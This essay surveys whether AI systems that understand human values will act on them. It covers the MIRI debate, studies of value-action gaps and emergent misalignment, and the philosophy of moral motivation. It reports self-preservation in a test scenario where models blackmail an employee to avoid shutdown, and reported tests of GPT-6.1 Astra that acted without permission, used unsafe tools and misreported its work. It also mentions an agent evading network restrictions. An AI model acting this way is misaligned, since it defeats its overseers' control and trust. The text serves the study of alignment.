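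Bensinger considers a version of this plan that relies more on language. Programmers would first solve what he calls the problem of meaning in general, so that the machine could work out what any instruction really means and would follow it. They would then tell it, "Satisfy my preferences." He contrasts this with solving the problem of preference in general, which means building a machine that works out people's preferences and satisfies them without relying on their instructions.

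The plan seems to replace a hard question about values with a question about language, which Bensinger doubts is easier. The brain may encode different kinds of content in quite different ways, so there may be no single method for finding out what people mean. Language may also be messier than values, or finding out what people prefer may be part of finding out what they mean. In the example of the patient's phone, the assistant can't interpret "quiet" without some idea of what she would hate to miss. Even a perfect interpreter would also need the goal of doing what it is told, and Bensinger remarks that the "do" in "do what you're told" leaves dangerous latitude.

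His other main point is about timing. He imagines that programmers begin with a simple "seed" program that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent. The finished machine could explain human values to them, but they can't use its advice to write the seed. An instruction like "When you are clever enough to understand what is good for people, adopt that as your goal" doesn't help either, because the programmers would have to express it in code, using signs of goodness they had chosen while they understood goodness imperfectly. If they chose slightly wrong, the later machine might see the mistake and have no reason to correct it.

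MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, draws a comparison with evolution. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who understand that this process produced their desires still have those desires and don't give up contraceptives. The agenda acknowledges that one shouldn't treat natural selection as a person, but the comparison doesn't depend on doing so.

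### What GPT-4 changed

A decade later, language models gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people asked. Barnett argued that Bensinger, Yudkowsky and their colleague Nate Soares should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than they had. He was careful not to say that they had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His argument separates three achievements:

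- **Understanding values:** a machine has the relevant knowledge somewhere inside it, but may lie about it or stay silent.
- **Specifying values:** people have a function that tells them how good or bad any outcome is.
- **Caring about values:** a machine is motivated to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

Barnett claims that GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably on the way to solving the problem of specifying values about as well as an ordinary person could. People can ask it whether an outcome is good and read the answer, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the outcome.

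His evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard is fairly strong. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. But the 2017 agenda also said that even if a system is clever enough to figure out the intended goals, people must still build it to pursue them. MIRI had described both problems, so GPT-4 could be good news about specifying goals and still leave open whether a system would care about them.

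Yudkowsky answered in 2024, in a comment on "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a parable he had written in 2007. In the parable, a device called an Outcome Pump brings about whatever its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be further from its centre, but does not specify that she should be alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky says the parable is about how much information has to get into a system's preferences before it can safely have enormous power. He suggests 13,333 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but says that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose roughly the same problem.

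Yudkowsky distinguishes this from getting the information into a system's beliefs. A machine needs only knowledge to predict which rescue the man would choose, and Yudkowsky says that in 2007 he would have called it obvious that a superintelligence could do so. A language model that answers questions about the burning building therefore does something he always expected. He likens the difference to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". It is also close to the difference between knowing what has personal significance for the man and having a functional goal of protecting it.

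He is right about this distinction, but it only partly answers Barnett, who had accepted it from the start. Bensinger concedes, in a remark that Barnett quotes, that he and Yudkowsky did not predict AI would become so good with language so early, before it could match people at science in general. A reply to Yudkowsky explains why this order matters. It had seemed that a machine must understand values before it can care about them, that understanding requires great capability, and that great capability is lethal in a machine that doesn't care. If understanding comes earlier, developers can train a machine towards values it already represents while it is still too weak to be lethal. The reply adds that a machine could meet the training target either by caring about those values or by deceiving its trainers.

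Others object that Yudkowsky discusses only what models know, when models trained to follow instructions also carry them out. Barnett makes this his main point in a later restatement, arguing that language models usually act as the user intended and don't push a literal reading to extremes. This counts against any prediction that AI systems in general would behave like Mickey's broom, but it doesn't establish how such systems would act with much more power or when nobody was checking. Experiments that compare models' conduct with the values they describe are better evidence on that question than their answers to ethical questions. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also shows that systems built on such models can do serious damage that nobody asked for.

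Barnett fairly complains that Yudkowsky's view is hard to test. If trouble starts only at some level of capability well above GPT-4's, he wants to know which level. He describes a future model that can work on virtual tasks for months as well as the top one per cent of people, follows instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down or modify it. He asks whether such a model would contradict the theory. Without an answer, a defender of the theory could say of any well-behaved model that it isn't powerful enough yet.

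Barnett suggests that people could in principle connect a good value function to a general-purpose maximiser and get a benevolent AI. But a model that judges outcomes as reliably as an ordinary person has been tested only on outcomes that people think to ask about, and a powerful maximiser would also search through bizarre ones. Gabriel warns that even if a stand-in for our goals is almost right, the outcome that scores highest on it could be disastrous. A language model would judge happiness far better than Yudkowsky's network trained on smiling faces, and would not count a smiley as happiness, but it might still give its highest score to something its developers never thought to test.

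### Pointing a system at what it has learned

Herd agrees with Bensinger that goals differ from knowledge, and he doesn't assume that a model's understanding brings motivation with it. But he thinks people can use that understanding by "pointing" the part of a system that drives its actions at a concept the system has already learned, such as human flourishing.

One example is training on human rankings. A model that has read a vast amount of text already represents the difference between a helpful answer and an insulting one, so the people who rank its answers don't have to teach it what an insult is. A limited number of rankings can therefore shift its behaviour over a very wide range of requests. Herd doesn't consider this method promising by itself. He has more hope for agents that are built from language models and given their main goals in plain English. He expects a sufficiently intelligent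 agent to pursue such goals with all the implications that the words have in context, though choosing the right words would still be difficult.

His remaining example is a plan by the researcher Steve Byrnes for machines that learn more as brains do. Developers pause the machine's training, get it to think about human flourishing and record which of its internal units become active. The machine's "critic" steers its decisions by scoring prospects, and the developers adjust it to give those units the highest value. According to Herd, the machine would then have a final goal of pursuing whatever its concept of human flourishing includes.

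Under this plan, the machine learns the concept, and adjusting the critic makes that concept a goal. Developers could use the same procedure to make the machine pursue their company's profits, or whatever frightens people most. In the second case, a better understanding of fear would make the machine more harmful to everyone else. Semantic competence makes almost any target easier to specify, good or bad, but someone still has to choose the target and make the system pursue it.

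Byrnes's plan also assumes that the active units represent flourishing itself, but they might instead represent essays about flourishing, or whatever people call flourishing. Herd accepts that his proposals give only a loose alignment in conditions like those of training. He leaves open whether it would last as the machine kept learning, changed itself or met unfamiliar situations.

Herd's plan can rely on a machine's understanding because he rejects Bensinger's assumption about timing. He says it would be "madness" to let a seed program learn before giving it goals if it could become superintelligent suddenly and unpredictably. Neural networks have instead improved at a fairly predictable pace, so developers can pause when a network understands a good deal about people but isn't yet superhuman. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a related point in The Hub, calling it a fallacy that human-level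 AI will just emerge. However, Herd expects the smooth progress to end once a system starts to direct its own learning, so his plan requires developers to recognise the right stage and stop there.

The 2013 essay's other assumptions also fit today's systems badly. Bensinger writes as if programmers give a machine an explicit utility function to maximise, but a language model's code contains no explicit goal. In this respect, language models are closer to Loosemore's swarm than to the logical machines he criticised. This makes a disaster from one badly worded goal less likely, but it also means that nobody can find out what the system is pursuing by reading its code.

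Bensinger also thought it much easier to reward a machine for being clever, which we can test against the world, than for answering ethical dilemmas correctly. Developers now use human rankings to reward ethical answers in large numbers, but the raters' approval is still an imperfect sign of goodness. Bensinger expected the programmers of a seed AI to use similarly imperfect signs.

How much this matters depends on what people want the machine to be. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the goal should be AI systems that follow instructions safely, not systems to which people hand the future. It says the most important motivations for that goal are those that make a system reject options for "rogue behavior", and that these leave much more room for error elsewhere. By that standard, it is tolerable for the patient's assistant to wrongly block her sister's calls,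 as long as it won't break into the sister's phone to find out what she wants.

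## Whether language models act on the values they can describe

The argument that a machine which understands people will do what they want assumes that understanding leads to action. Researchers can test this assumption in language models by separately measuring how well a model handles value words such as "loyal" or "harmful" and what it does when it has a choice. In some experiments, models describe a value correctly but act against it. In others, a system learns people's values more easily if it categorizes things roughly as they do.

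A language model can fail to act on a value it describes for several reasons. Suppose the patient's assistant program says that her sister's messages are private, and then reads them. It may be pursuing a different goal, such as keeping the patient on her phone. It may have only a weak disposition to respect privacy, which certain wordings of a request can override. Or it may have mistaken the messages for the patient's own. In all three cases it could still write a good essay on privacy, but better information about whose messages they were would help only in the last.

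### Stated values and chosen actions

People often fail to act on values they profess, and social scientists call this the value-action gap. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) looked for the same gap in seven language models. The study combined 56 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as equality, loyalty and social power, with 12 countries and 11 topics. For every combination, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

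Each of the seven models then rated how far it agreed with a value in a given setting, such as work in India, and separately chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues put every question in eight wordings and averaged the answers, so that one odd phrasing wouldn't decide the result. The stated value and the chosen action conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of 7,392 cases, depending on the model.

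Their main measure, an F1 score, makes the gap look wider. It runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well the two answers match in cases where a model rejects a value. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 overall and GPT-3.5-turbo only 0.18. But the models rejected values in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases, so a modest number of mismatches lowers the score a lot, and Shen and colleagues estimate that guessing would score about 0.3. The simple percentage of matching answers makes the gap look narrower, because a model that accepted values at random three times out of four would still match itself in about 62 per cent of cases. The models' answers matched in 81 to 86 per cent of cases, which is better than chance but not very reliable.

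Some mismatches may result from the actions the models had to choose from. On religion in the United States, one model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagreed with them. That option contrasts public criticism with "unwavering support" in every instance, which many loyal people would refuse to give. On work in India, a model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, as most competent managers do.

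The gaps also varied with the setting. In GPT-4o-mini, the value "choosing own goals" had the widest gap of all in the Philippines and a small one in the United States. A settled goal of undermining people's independence would probably have shown up in both countries, so the better explanation seems to be a weak disposition that depends on context, or an ambiguous question. Choosing a description of an action also differs from acting, and Shen and colleagues accept that a forced choice between two options may oversimplify real decisions.

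### Models that change after training on bad examples

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training only on computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, while training on secure code had no such effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as a rise in misaligned behaviour that narrow training causes outside the subject of that training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on insecure code would confront the person with a gun and make them beg for their life, while the version trained on secure code would "end the friendship".

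This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to drop its safeguards. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the altered models can still refuse direct requests for harm while giving worse answers to open-ended questions.

The follow-up studies mostly test how models describe themselves, so it is harder to tell whether the altered models still describe human values correctly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to realign the models with correct answers and secure code. At each stage they scored the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts, asked the models to choose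 between harmful and harmless intentions, and asked them whether they were harmful. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

| Models | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions chosen | Harmfulness by own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

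Across all 15 models, including the originals, models that behaved more harmfully also tended to describe themselves as more harmful (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). A model has to use "harmful" roughly as people do to call itself harmful in roughly the right cases, so the word seems to have kept its semantic meaning. But after the corrective training, the trivia models (second row) almost always chose harmless intentions and still gave many harmful answers. Most of this gap between intentions and answers came from the two smaller sizes.

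Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a wider gap. They trained six copies of the model Qwen 2.5 32B, each on bad material from a different field, and asked each copy 350 questions. They also asked each copy whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or of a misaligned one. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96 per cent of the time. The copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet in ten attempts at each question, the code copy gave at least one harmful answer to 65 per cent of the questions, the security copy to 97 per cent and the legal copy to 92 per cent.

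The copy trained on insecure code also usually failed to predict its own harmful answers. When shown one of its answers beside a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to give, it chose its own 97 per cent of the time if that answer was harmless and 14 per cent if it was harmful. It could evidently tell the two kinds of answer apart, so it was wrong about its own behaviour rather than about harm. The results were less clear when the copies were tested more directly by rating answers for harmfulness. They rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. Bad training may have damaged their ability to judge harm, but Weckauff and colleagues note that any rater who is unsure and chooses scores nearer the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern.

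*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) offers indirect evidence that a model can still tell right from wrong after being trained to behave badly. Kolář trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to hack code, then had it review its own answers for ethics and learn to avoid those that failed. The model recovered from every stage of the bad training, and he concludes that it could still tell right from wrong. But the bad training had done only slight damage, since models without the ethics training averaged 85 out of 100 for alignment, compared with 91 for models with it. The method also relies on the judgements of a frozen copy of the model. If that copy was made before the bad training, its judgements are evidence only of the model's ability before that training.

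These models don't clearly have a new goal of hurting people. The copies that Weckauff and colleagues tested were inconsistent, since every one had a higher rate of harmful answers when judged by the worst of ten attempts than by a single attempt. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade and Zhou, 2026) argues that the bad training destabilises a model's aligned character, weakening its disposition to behave well, and does not give it a coherent villainous character. After such training, the models in that study gave fragmented accounts of who they were and recognised their own writing only about as well as chance. Training models to recognise their own writing reduced the misalignment.

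Weckauff and colleagues also gave three of the harmful copies 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious and to have feelings. Harmful answers became rarer, but 600 examples in which the assistant *denies* being conscious reduced them by a similar amount. Claims about feelings are therefore poor evidence of what governs a model's conduct. Comparing what a model says with what it does also can't show whether anything matters to the model.

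### Teaching a model the reasons

Training a model to explain values might improve only its explanations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, an AI agent reads emails revealing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but that a shutdown would stop it from serving American interests, its "primary goal" in the scenario. If its written reasoning is a fair guide, the model recognised what it was doing but acted on a competing goal.

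Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials, averaged over this scenario and two others about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turns down very similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

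Another set of transcripts contained no temptations for the assistant. Instead, users who could get something they reasonably wanted by breaking a norm or evading oversight asked it for advice, and it gave them a thoughtful answer. Training the model to explain values to other people in this way also changed its own behaviour, bringing the rate down to about 1 per cent with one twenty-eighth of the text that the first kind of training needed for the same result.

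Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and models that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less. But models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and even the later Claude Opus 4.5 did this.

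It isn't certain that the reasons caused the improvement. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice transcripts to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent. The better transcripts may therefore have differed in overall quality as well as in their reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios, and that a score of zero doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

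They suspect that the original failures came partly from Claude misreading the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AI characters in fiction often do. In the sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. *AM-Bench* (2026) finds other signs that models don't always understand what they are doing. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and three other models misbehaved, they more often showed a partial understanding of the situation than a full one. One agent gave sensible efficiency reasons for using an old connection to a computer system but never acknowledged that the choice might be unapproved.

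*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that explaining values keeps a model acting on them. It compares constitutions that contain the same rules but justify them by appeal to a value, present them as the model's own, or give no justification. The justification made little difference, either after the models had learned the rules or after further training had rewarded them for breaking the rules. After this further training, the models justified breaking the rules in their written reasoning, so skill at explaining values can also be used to make excuses.

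The two results are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues changed how thoroughly a model reasoned about particular cases, and did not test their method against rewards for bad behaviour. They explicitly don't claim it would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating. The reasons a model learns can also support bad behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that small models generalise a behaviour to new situations better when they also learn the reason for it, and one of the behaviours it studies is resisting shutdown.

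### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a highly capable model meant to work with little human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, internal tests found that it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. (An agent that got round OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September was running on a different model.)

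The same model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits. One possible explanation is that training a model to push through obstacles strengthens its goal of finishing the task until that goal outweighs its disposition to ask first. But a model that didn't realise it needed permission would behave in much the same way, and OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause.

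The reports about Astra are evidence that a very capable model can fail to stay within its limits. Astra could almost certainly explain why a builder should ask before knocking down a wall, but the reports give no figures and don't compare its conduct with its answers to questions about permission or honesty. They therefore don't measure a gap between describing a value and acting on it.

### Learning values by watching people

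A system can also get someone's values wrong because it doesn't represent the world as she does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues study this in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). They use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers from someone's actions what rewards she is pursuing, instead of learning how to act from rewards it receives. They treat the inferred rewards as a stand-in for her values.

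In their example, Alice wants a coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard with buildings all round it. Some of the buildings are unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that she can walk through them, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer sees her route, *ζ*, and works out how probable each set of rewards *R* is:

P(*R* | *ζ*) = P(*ζ* | *R*) P(*R*) / P(*ζ*)

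On the right, P(*R*) is how probable the observer thought *R* was beforehand, and P(*ζ* | *R*) is how likely Alice would be to take this route if *R* were correct. Dividing by P(*ζ*) makes the results add up to 1. The standard method works out P(*ζ* | *R*) on the true map, where anyone who preferred the bakery would have cut through an unlocked building. It therefore infers that Alice prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues have the observer estimate Alice's own map, *T̃*, at the same time:

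P(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) = P(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*) / P(*ζ*)

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can change. Suppose the observer sees Alice make three trips. On two of them, the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the fast-food place. On the third, in another part of town, the bakery is on an open street and she goes to the bakery. Assume that people choose the place that fits their preferences and their map 95 per cent of the time, and that the four possibilities below are equally likely at first.

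| Alice prefers | She knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |

The standard observer considers only the two rows marked "Yes" and is 95 per cent sure that Alice prefers fast food. An observer that considers all four rows is about 90 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

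Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. In the case that matches Alice's, the standard observer was confidently wrong, while the observer that also estimated the walker's map was right. When 100 people were given the same problems, 70 per cent worked out the walker's real preference in this hardest case, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier cases.

They also give a limit on how much worse a system can do on the true task if it ignores the other person's map:

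gap ≤ *γ* |*R*|ᵐᵃˣ / (1 − *γ*)² × max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁

Here |*R*|ᵐᵃˣ is the size of the largest reward, the last term is the greatest mismatch between the true map and hers, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count, from 0 to 1. The fraction multiplies the largest reward by 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and by 9,900 when it is 0.99. The possible loss therefore grows very quickly as later rewards count for more, though the formula gives only the worst case.

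The observer fails here because it misreads the situation. Its only goal could be to give Alice what she wants, and it could still bring her the wrong coffee. The remedy worked because the researchers told the observer in advance which feature of the maze a walker might have missed, and they accept that real settings have countless such features. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values. That claim is too strong for the locked medicine cabinet, which has no concepts to align, but it is much more plausible for a system that has to learn people's values by watching them.

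Shared concepts may also make learning safer. A robot scolded for stealing sweets should learn not to steal, rather than to avoid sweets. Which lesson it learns depends on which actions it treats as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked people to rate the morality of 50 actions from 0 to 100 and to judge how similar the actions were. They then collected similarity judgements for the same actions from 20 language models and text-embedding models.

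For each model, a simple learning program used that model's similarities to predict which actions people would approve of. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten actions and received a reward close to the human rating. It trained on 25 of the 50 actions and then chose among the other 25. The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the better the program's choices and the fewer immoral actions it took. The results were similar for other qualities, including honesty and fairness, except for an action's difficulty, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that the study is narrow because it used only 50 actions and English-speaking internet users in the United States.

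In their theoretical analysis, the learner predicts the ratings of new actions, *ŷ*, with this formula:

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

The ratings the program has already received are *y*. The table *K* records how similar the old actions are to one another, and *K*\* records how similar they are to the new ones. Each prediction is a weighted sum of old ratings, with weights that depend only on similarity. So if someone reversed the sign of every rating, the predictions would reverse too, and the same human-like similarities would help the program find the actions that people consider worst. In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues rewarded the program for choosing actions with long descriptions, and human-like similarities no longer worked best. Human-like concepts led to better conduct in the main experiment because the researchers rewarded the program for choosing actions that people approved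 of.

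## Whether understanding "good" requires being moved by it

A clerk can understand "The scan is on Thursday" without caring when the scan is. It is less clear that someone can understand "good" or "wrong" without caring, because some philosophers explain the meaning of these words partly by the attitudes people express with them. On this view, someone who felt nothing about anything she called wrong would not fully understand the word. This suggests a hopeful argument that any machine which fully understood "wrong" would have a motive to avoid what is wrong.

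### Emotive meaning

Suppose a hospital brings a donor's scan forward by three weeks, so another patient waits longer. Two managers agree on all the facts, including how ill both people are and how much the donor gave. One says the change was wrong and the other says it wasn't. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson discussed disputes like this in "The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* dates to 1937. On his view, the managers could share all their beliefs and still disagree in attitude. One disapproves of the change and wants the other to disapprove too.

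*Emotive Meaning* (Phillips, 1998) explains that a term has descriptive meaning if it states facts, and emotive meaning if it expresses the speaker's attitudes or excites attitudes in others. Allan finds both emotive functions in Stevenson's account, on which a speaker who uses an ethical word expresses an attitude and invites the hearer to share it. Stevenson roughly paraphrased "This is good" as "I approve of this; do so as well." He borrowed the term "emotive meaning" from Ogden and Richards, though *Emotive Meaning* notes that he changed it considerably because he wanted a new theory of ethics and they did not. He particularly wanted to explain why someone who recognises that a thing is good thereby becomes more inclined to act in its favour, which he called the "magnetism" of goodness.

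This seems to make personal significance part of semantic meaning. But Stevenson defined emotive meaning as a word's tendency, acquired through the history of its use, to express or evoke feelings. Emotive meaning therefore belongs to a word in a language, not to one person at one time. A manager who calls the change wrong only to please her colleague uses a word with the same emotive meaning as a manager who is furious about it.

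Phillips reports a more basic objection, that emotive meaning may not be a kind of meaning at all. Expressing and exciting attitudes may just be something speakers sometimes do with moral words. For example, a manager who hasn't made up her mind can say, "If moving the donor was wrong, we should apologise", without expressing disapproval. If she later decides, "Moving the donor was wrong", she can infer that the hospital should apologise. The inference is valid only if "wrong" has the same content in both sentences, so that content can't simply be the disapproval she expresses in the second. The philosopher Peter Geach made this argument famous, and defenders of emotivism have been trying to answer it since.

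### Knowing what feelings a word carries

The psychologist Charles Osgood tried to measure the feelings that words carry. He and his colleagues described their method, the semantic differential, in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). People rate a word on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as "good" and "bad". In an early study, 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 of these scales. Ratings on many of the scales were correlated, so Osgood could summarise most of the pattern with three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation accounted for by far the largest share of the pattern.

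These ratings capture a word's affective connotation, not its reference. "Hero" and "success" might get almost the same ratings although one applies to people and the other to outcomes. To compare two sets of ratings, Osgood used the distance between them:

*D* = √(Σ *dⱼ*²)

Here *dⱼ* is the difference between the two ratings on scale *j*. Suppose a pickpocket who is proud of his trade rates the word "thief" and then guesses how most people would rate it.

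| Ratings of "thief" | Bad (1) to good (7) | Weak (1) to strong (7) | Passive (1) to active (7) | Distance from most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| The pickpocket's own | 6 | 5 | 6 | √(4² + 1² + 0²) ≈ 4.1 |
| The pickpocket's guess | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The pickpocket knows the word's usual connotation but doesn't share the feeling. He needs to know it to judge what not to say about his work. Osgood asked people to judge words by "what these things mean to you", which invites them to report their own feeling (the second row), but a respondent who wanted to seem respectable would give the usual connotation (the third row). A language model could also learn the third row from text, since people write a great deal about thieves and usually make their opinion of them clear. If the model gave the third row, that would be evidence that it knows the connotation, but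 wouldn't show whether it feels anything.

### From understanding to safety

Many philosophers accept a version of Stevenson's "magnetism" without accepting his theory of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines this view, motivational internalism, as the claim that a person can't sincerely make a moral judgement without having at least some motivation to abide by it. Externalists reply that this connection is common but contingent, because a moral judgement motivates people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be moral.

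The philosopher Michael Smith bases an argument for internalism on what happens when people change their minds about what is right. If the manager who defended the donor's early scan comes to think it was wrong, her colleagues will expect her to stop approving such changes. Internalists explain this by the nature of the judgement itself. Smith thinks externalists have to suppose that she wants to do whatever is right, and has learned what that is. He calls that motive a fetish, because a good person cares about the waiting patient directly. Externalists answer that she can care about both the patient and doing right, which seems true of most decent people.

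The argument about machines takes internalism a little further, from judging to understanding:

1. Whoever fully understands "wrong" has some motivation against whatever she judges wrong.
2. A superintelligent machine would fully understand "wrong".
3. So it would have some motivation against whatever it judged wrong.
4. A machine with that motivation would do no wrong.
5. So a superintelligent machine would be safe.

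The fourth step is the easiest to reject. Nearly all internalists today accept that competing desires can outweigh moral motivation, and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it altogether. A machine could have a slight aversion to what it judged wrong and a much stronger goal of finishing its task. Its moral judgements would also have to be correct, because a sincere persecutor acts on his moral judgements too.

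Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* sets out a version of the argument, described by Olle Häggström, that deals with mistaken judgements. If there are objective moral truths and people can know them, a superintelligence would presumably know them too, and internalism would then guarantee it some motivation to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such truths, while 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. At most 41 per cent can therefore favour both realism and internalism, and Dung suspects that realists are especially likely to be externalists.

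### The amoralist

The standard objection to the first premise, made by David Brink and other externalists, is that there could be an amoralist, someone who makes moral judgements competently but is indifferent to them. She may know that it is wrong to let the donor jump the queue and still ask why that should matter to her. Brink grants that most people care, perhaps because sympathy is a deep feature of human psychology, but he thinks this is a fact about people rather than about the meaning of "wrong".

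R. M. Hare replied that the amoralist uses moral words in "inverted commas". An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence might tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong". He means roughly that it is the sort of thing other people call wrong. He can apply the word accurately without making a moral judgement of his own.

Hare's reply works well for the criminal, but less well for an amoralist who disagrees with everyone around her. Suppose a woman concludes from an argument about animal suffering that eating meat is wrong. Her friends all think it is fine, and she orders steak without any reluctance. When she calls eating meat wrong, she can't be reporting what the people around her call wrong. An internalist can say that she is referring to some other group's standards, or that she isn't sincere, but they seem to be drawing that conclusion from their theory before they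 have any evidence about her.

Smith weakens internalism to allow for people who judge an act right but are not moved to do it. He thinks that to judge an act right is to judge that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Someone who makes this judgement and remains unmoved is failing by her own standards, so the connection between moral judgement and motivation holds only for practically rational people. Others restrict it to psychologically normal people. Shankar defends Smith differently, arguing that the amoralist may show only that people can fail to act on moral motivation, not that they can lack it.

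The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that is difficult for all of these versions of internalism. A woman who has helped the sick and poor for twenty years decides that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help, but the judgement no longer moves her, and she is neither depressed nor confused. Some internalists answer that her judgement counts as moral because it is suitably connected to earlier ones that did move her. Others appeal to her community, where beliefs like hers generally motivate people. These replies may save internalism, but a machine could meet their conditions without any moral motivation. If it is enough that the surrounding community cares about what is wrong, a machine that learned the word "wrong" from people might count as making moral judgements.

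### Offenders who may know and not care

Psychopaths are obvious candidates for real amoralists. Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men from outside the centre. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five, and the other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

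All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. They also gave similar answers when a questionnaire asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. But in a separate stress test, cortisol rose in both comparison groups but not significantly in the psychopaths, which fits other evidence that their emotional responses are flat. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

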